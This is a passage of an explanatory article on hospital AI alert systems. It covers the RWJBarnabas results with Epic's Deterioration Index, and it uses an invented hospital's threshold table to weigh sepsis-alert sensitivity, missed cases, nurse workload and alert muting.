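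RWJBarnabas Health, a real hospital group, sent alerts from a different Epic model automatically to rapid response teams, which treat patients who suddenly deteriorate. The model, called the Deterioration Index, predicts that a patient is getting worse for any reason. Deaths fell by 18 per cent, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes the result as an association, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of it. The teams also had more calls to answer. The result is encouraging for giving alerts to people with the time and authority to act, but it doesn't show that sepsis alerts would work equally well.

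### Moving the threshold

The invented hospital can reduce the nurses' work by raising the threshold, or find more cases by lowering it. Suppose its local test gave these results:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a day | Missed cases | Share right | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 96% | 51 | 8 | 23% | 4.3 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 114 | 4 | 14% | 9.5 hours |
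| Low | 90% | 80% | 214 | 2 | 8% | 17.8 hours |

Going from the high setting to the middle one finds four more cases and takes about five more hours of checking. Going from middle to low finds only two more and takes over eight more hours. The developer can't judge whether that is worthwhile, because it depends on what else the nurses would be doing.

At the high threshold, ward nurses could probably check the alerts themselves. But the alerts would miss eight patients a day, so routine observations would matter more, and the hospital might need a second screening method. At the low threshold, the hospital would need a dedicated team around the clock, and doctors would have to guard against giving antibiotics to people who don't need them. Epic made a similar point in 2021, in reply to the Michigan researchers, who had used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Healthcare IT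 News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's view that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, suits doctors and nurses.

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. To find 60 per cent of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan but at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have had fewer alerts to check but found fewer cases. Its nurses might have welcomed the change without knowing about the additional missed cases.

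Muting repeat alerts also changes the duties. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues modelled the same rule, the AUC across all predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm muted a later true one. If the invented hospital mutes alerts, its directors should include muting in the local test, and the review nurse should recheck each patient whose alerts are muted before the eight hours are up.
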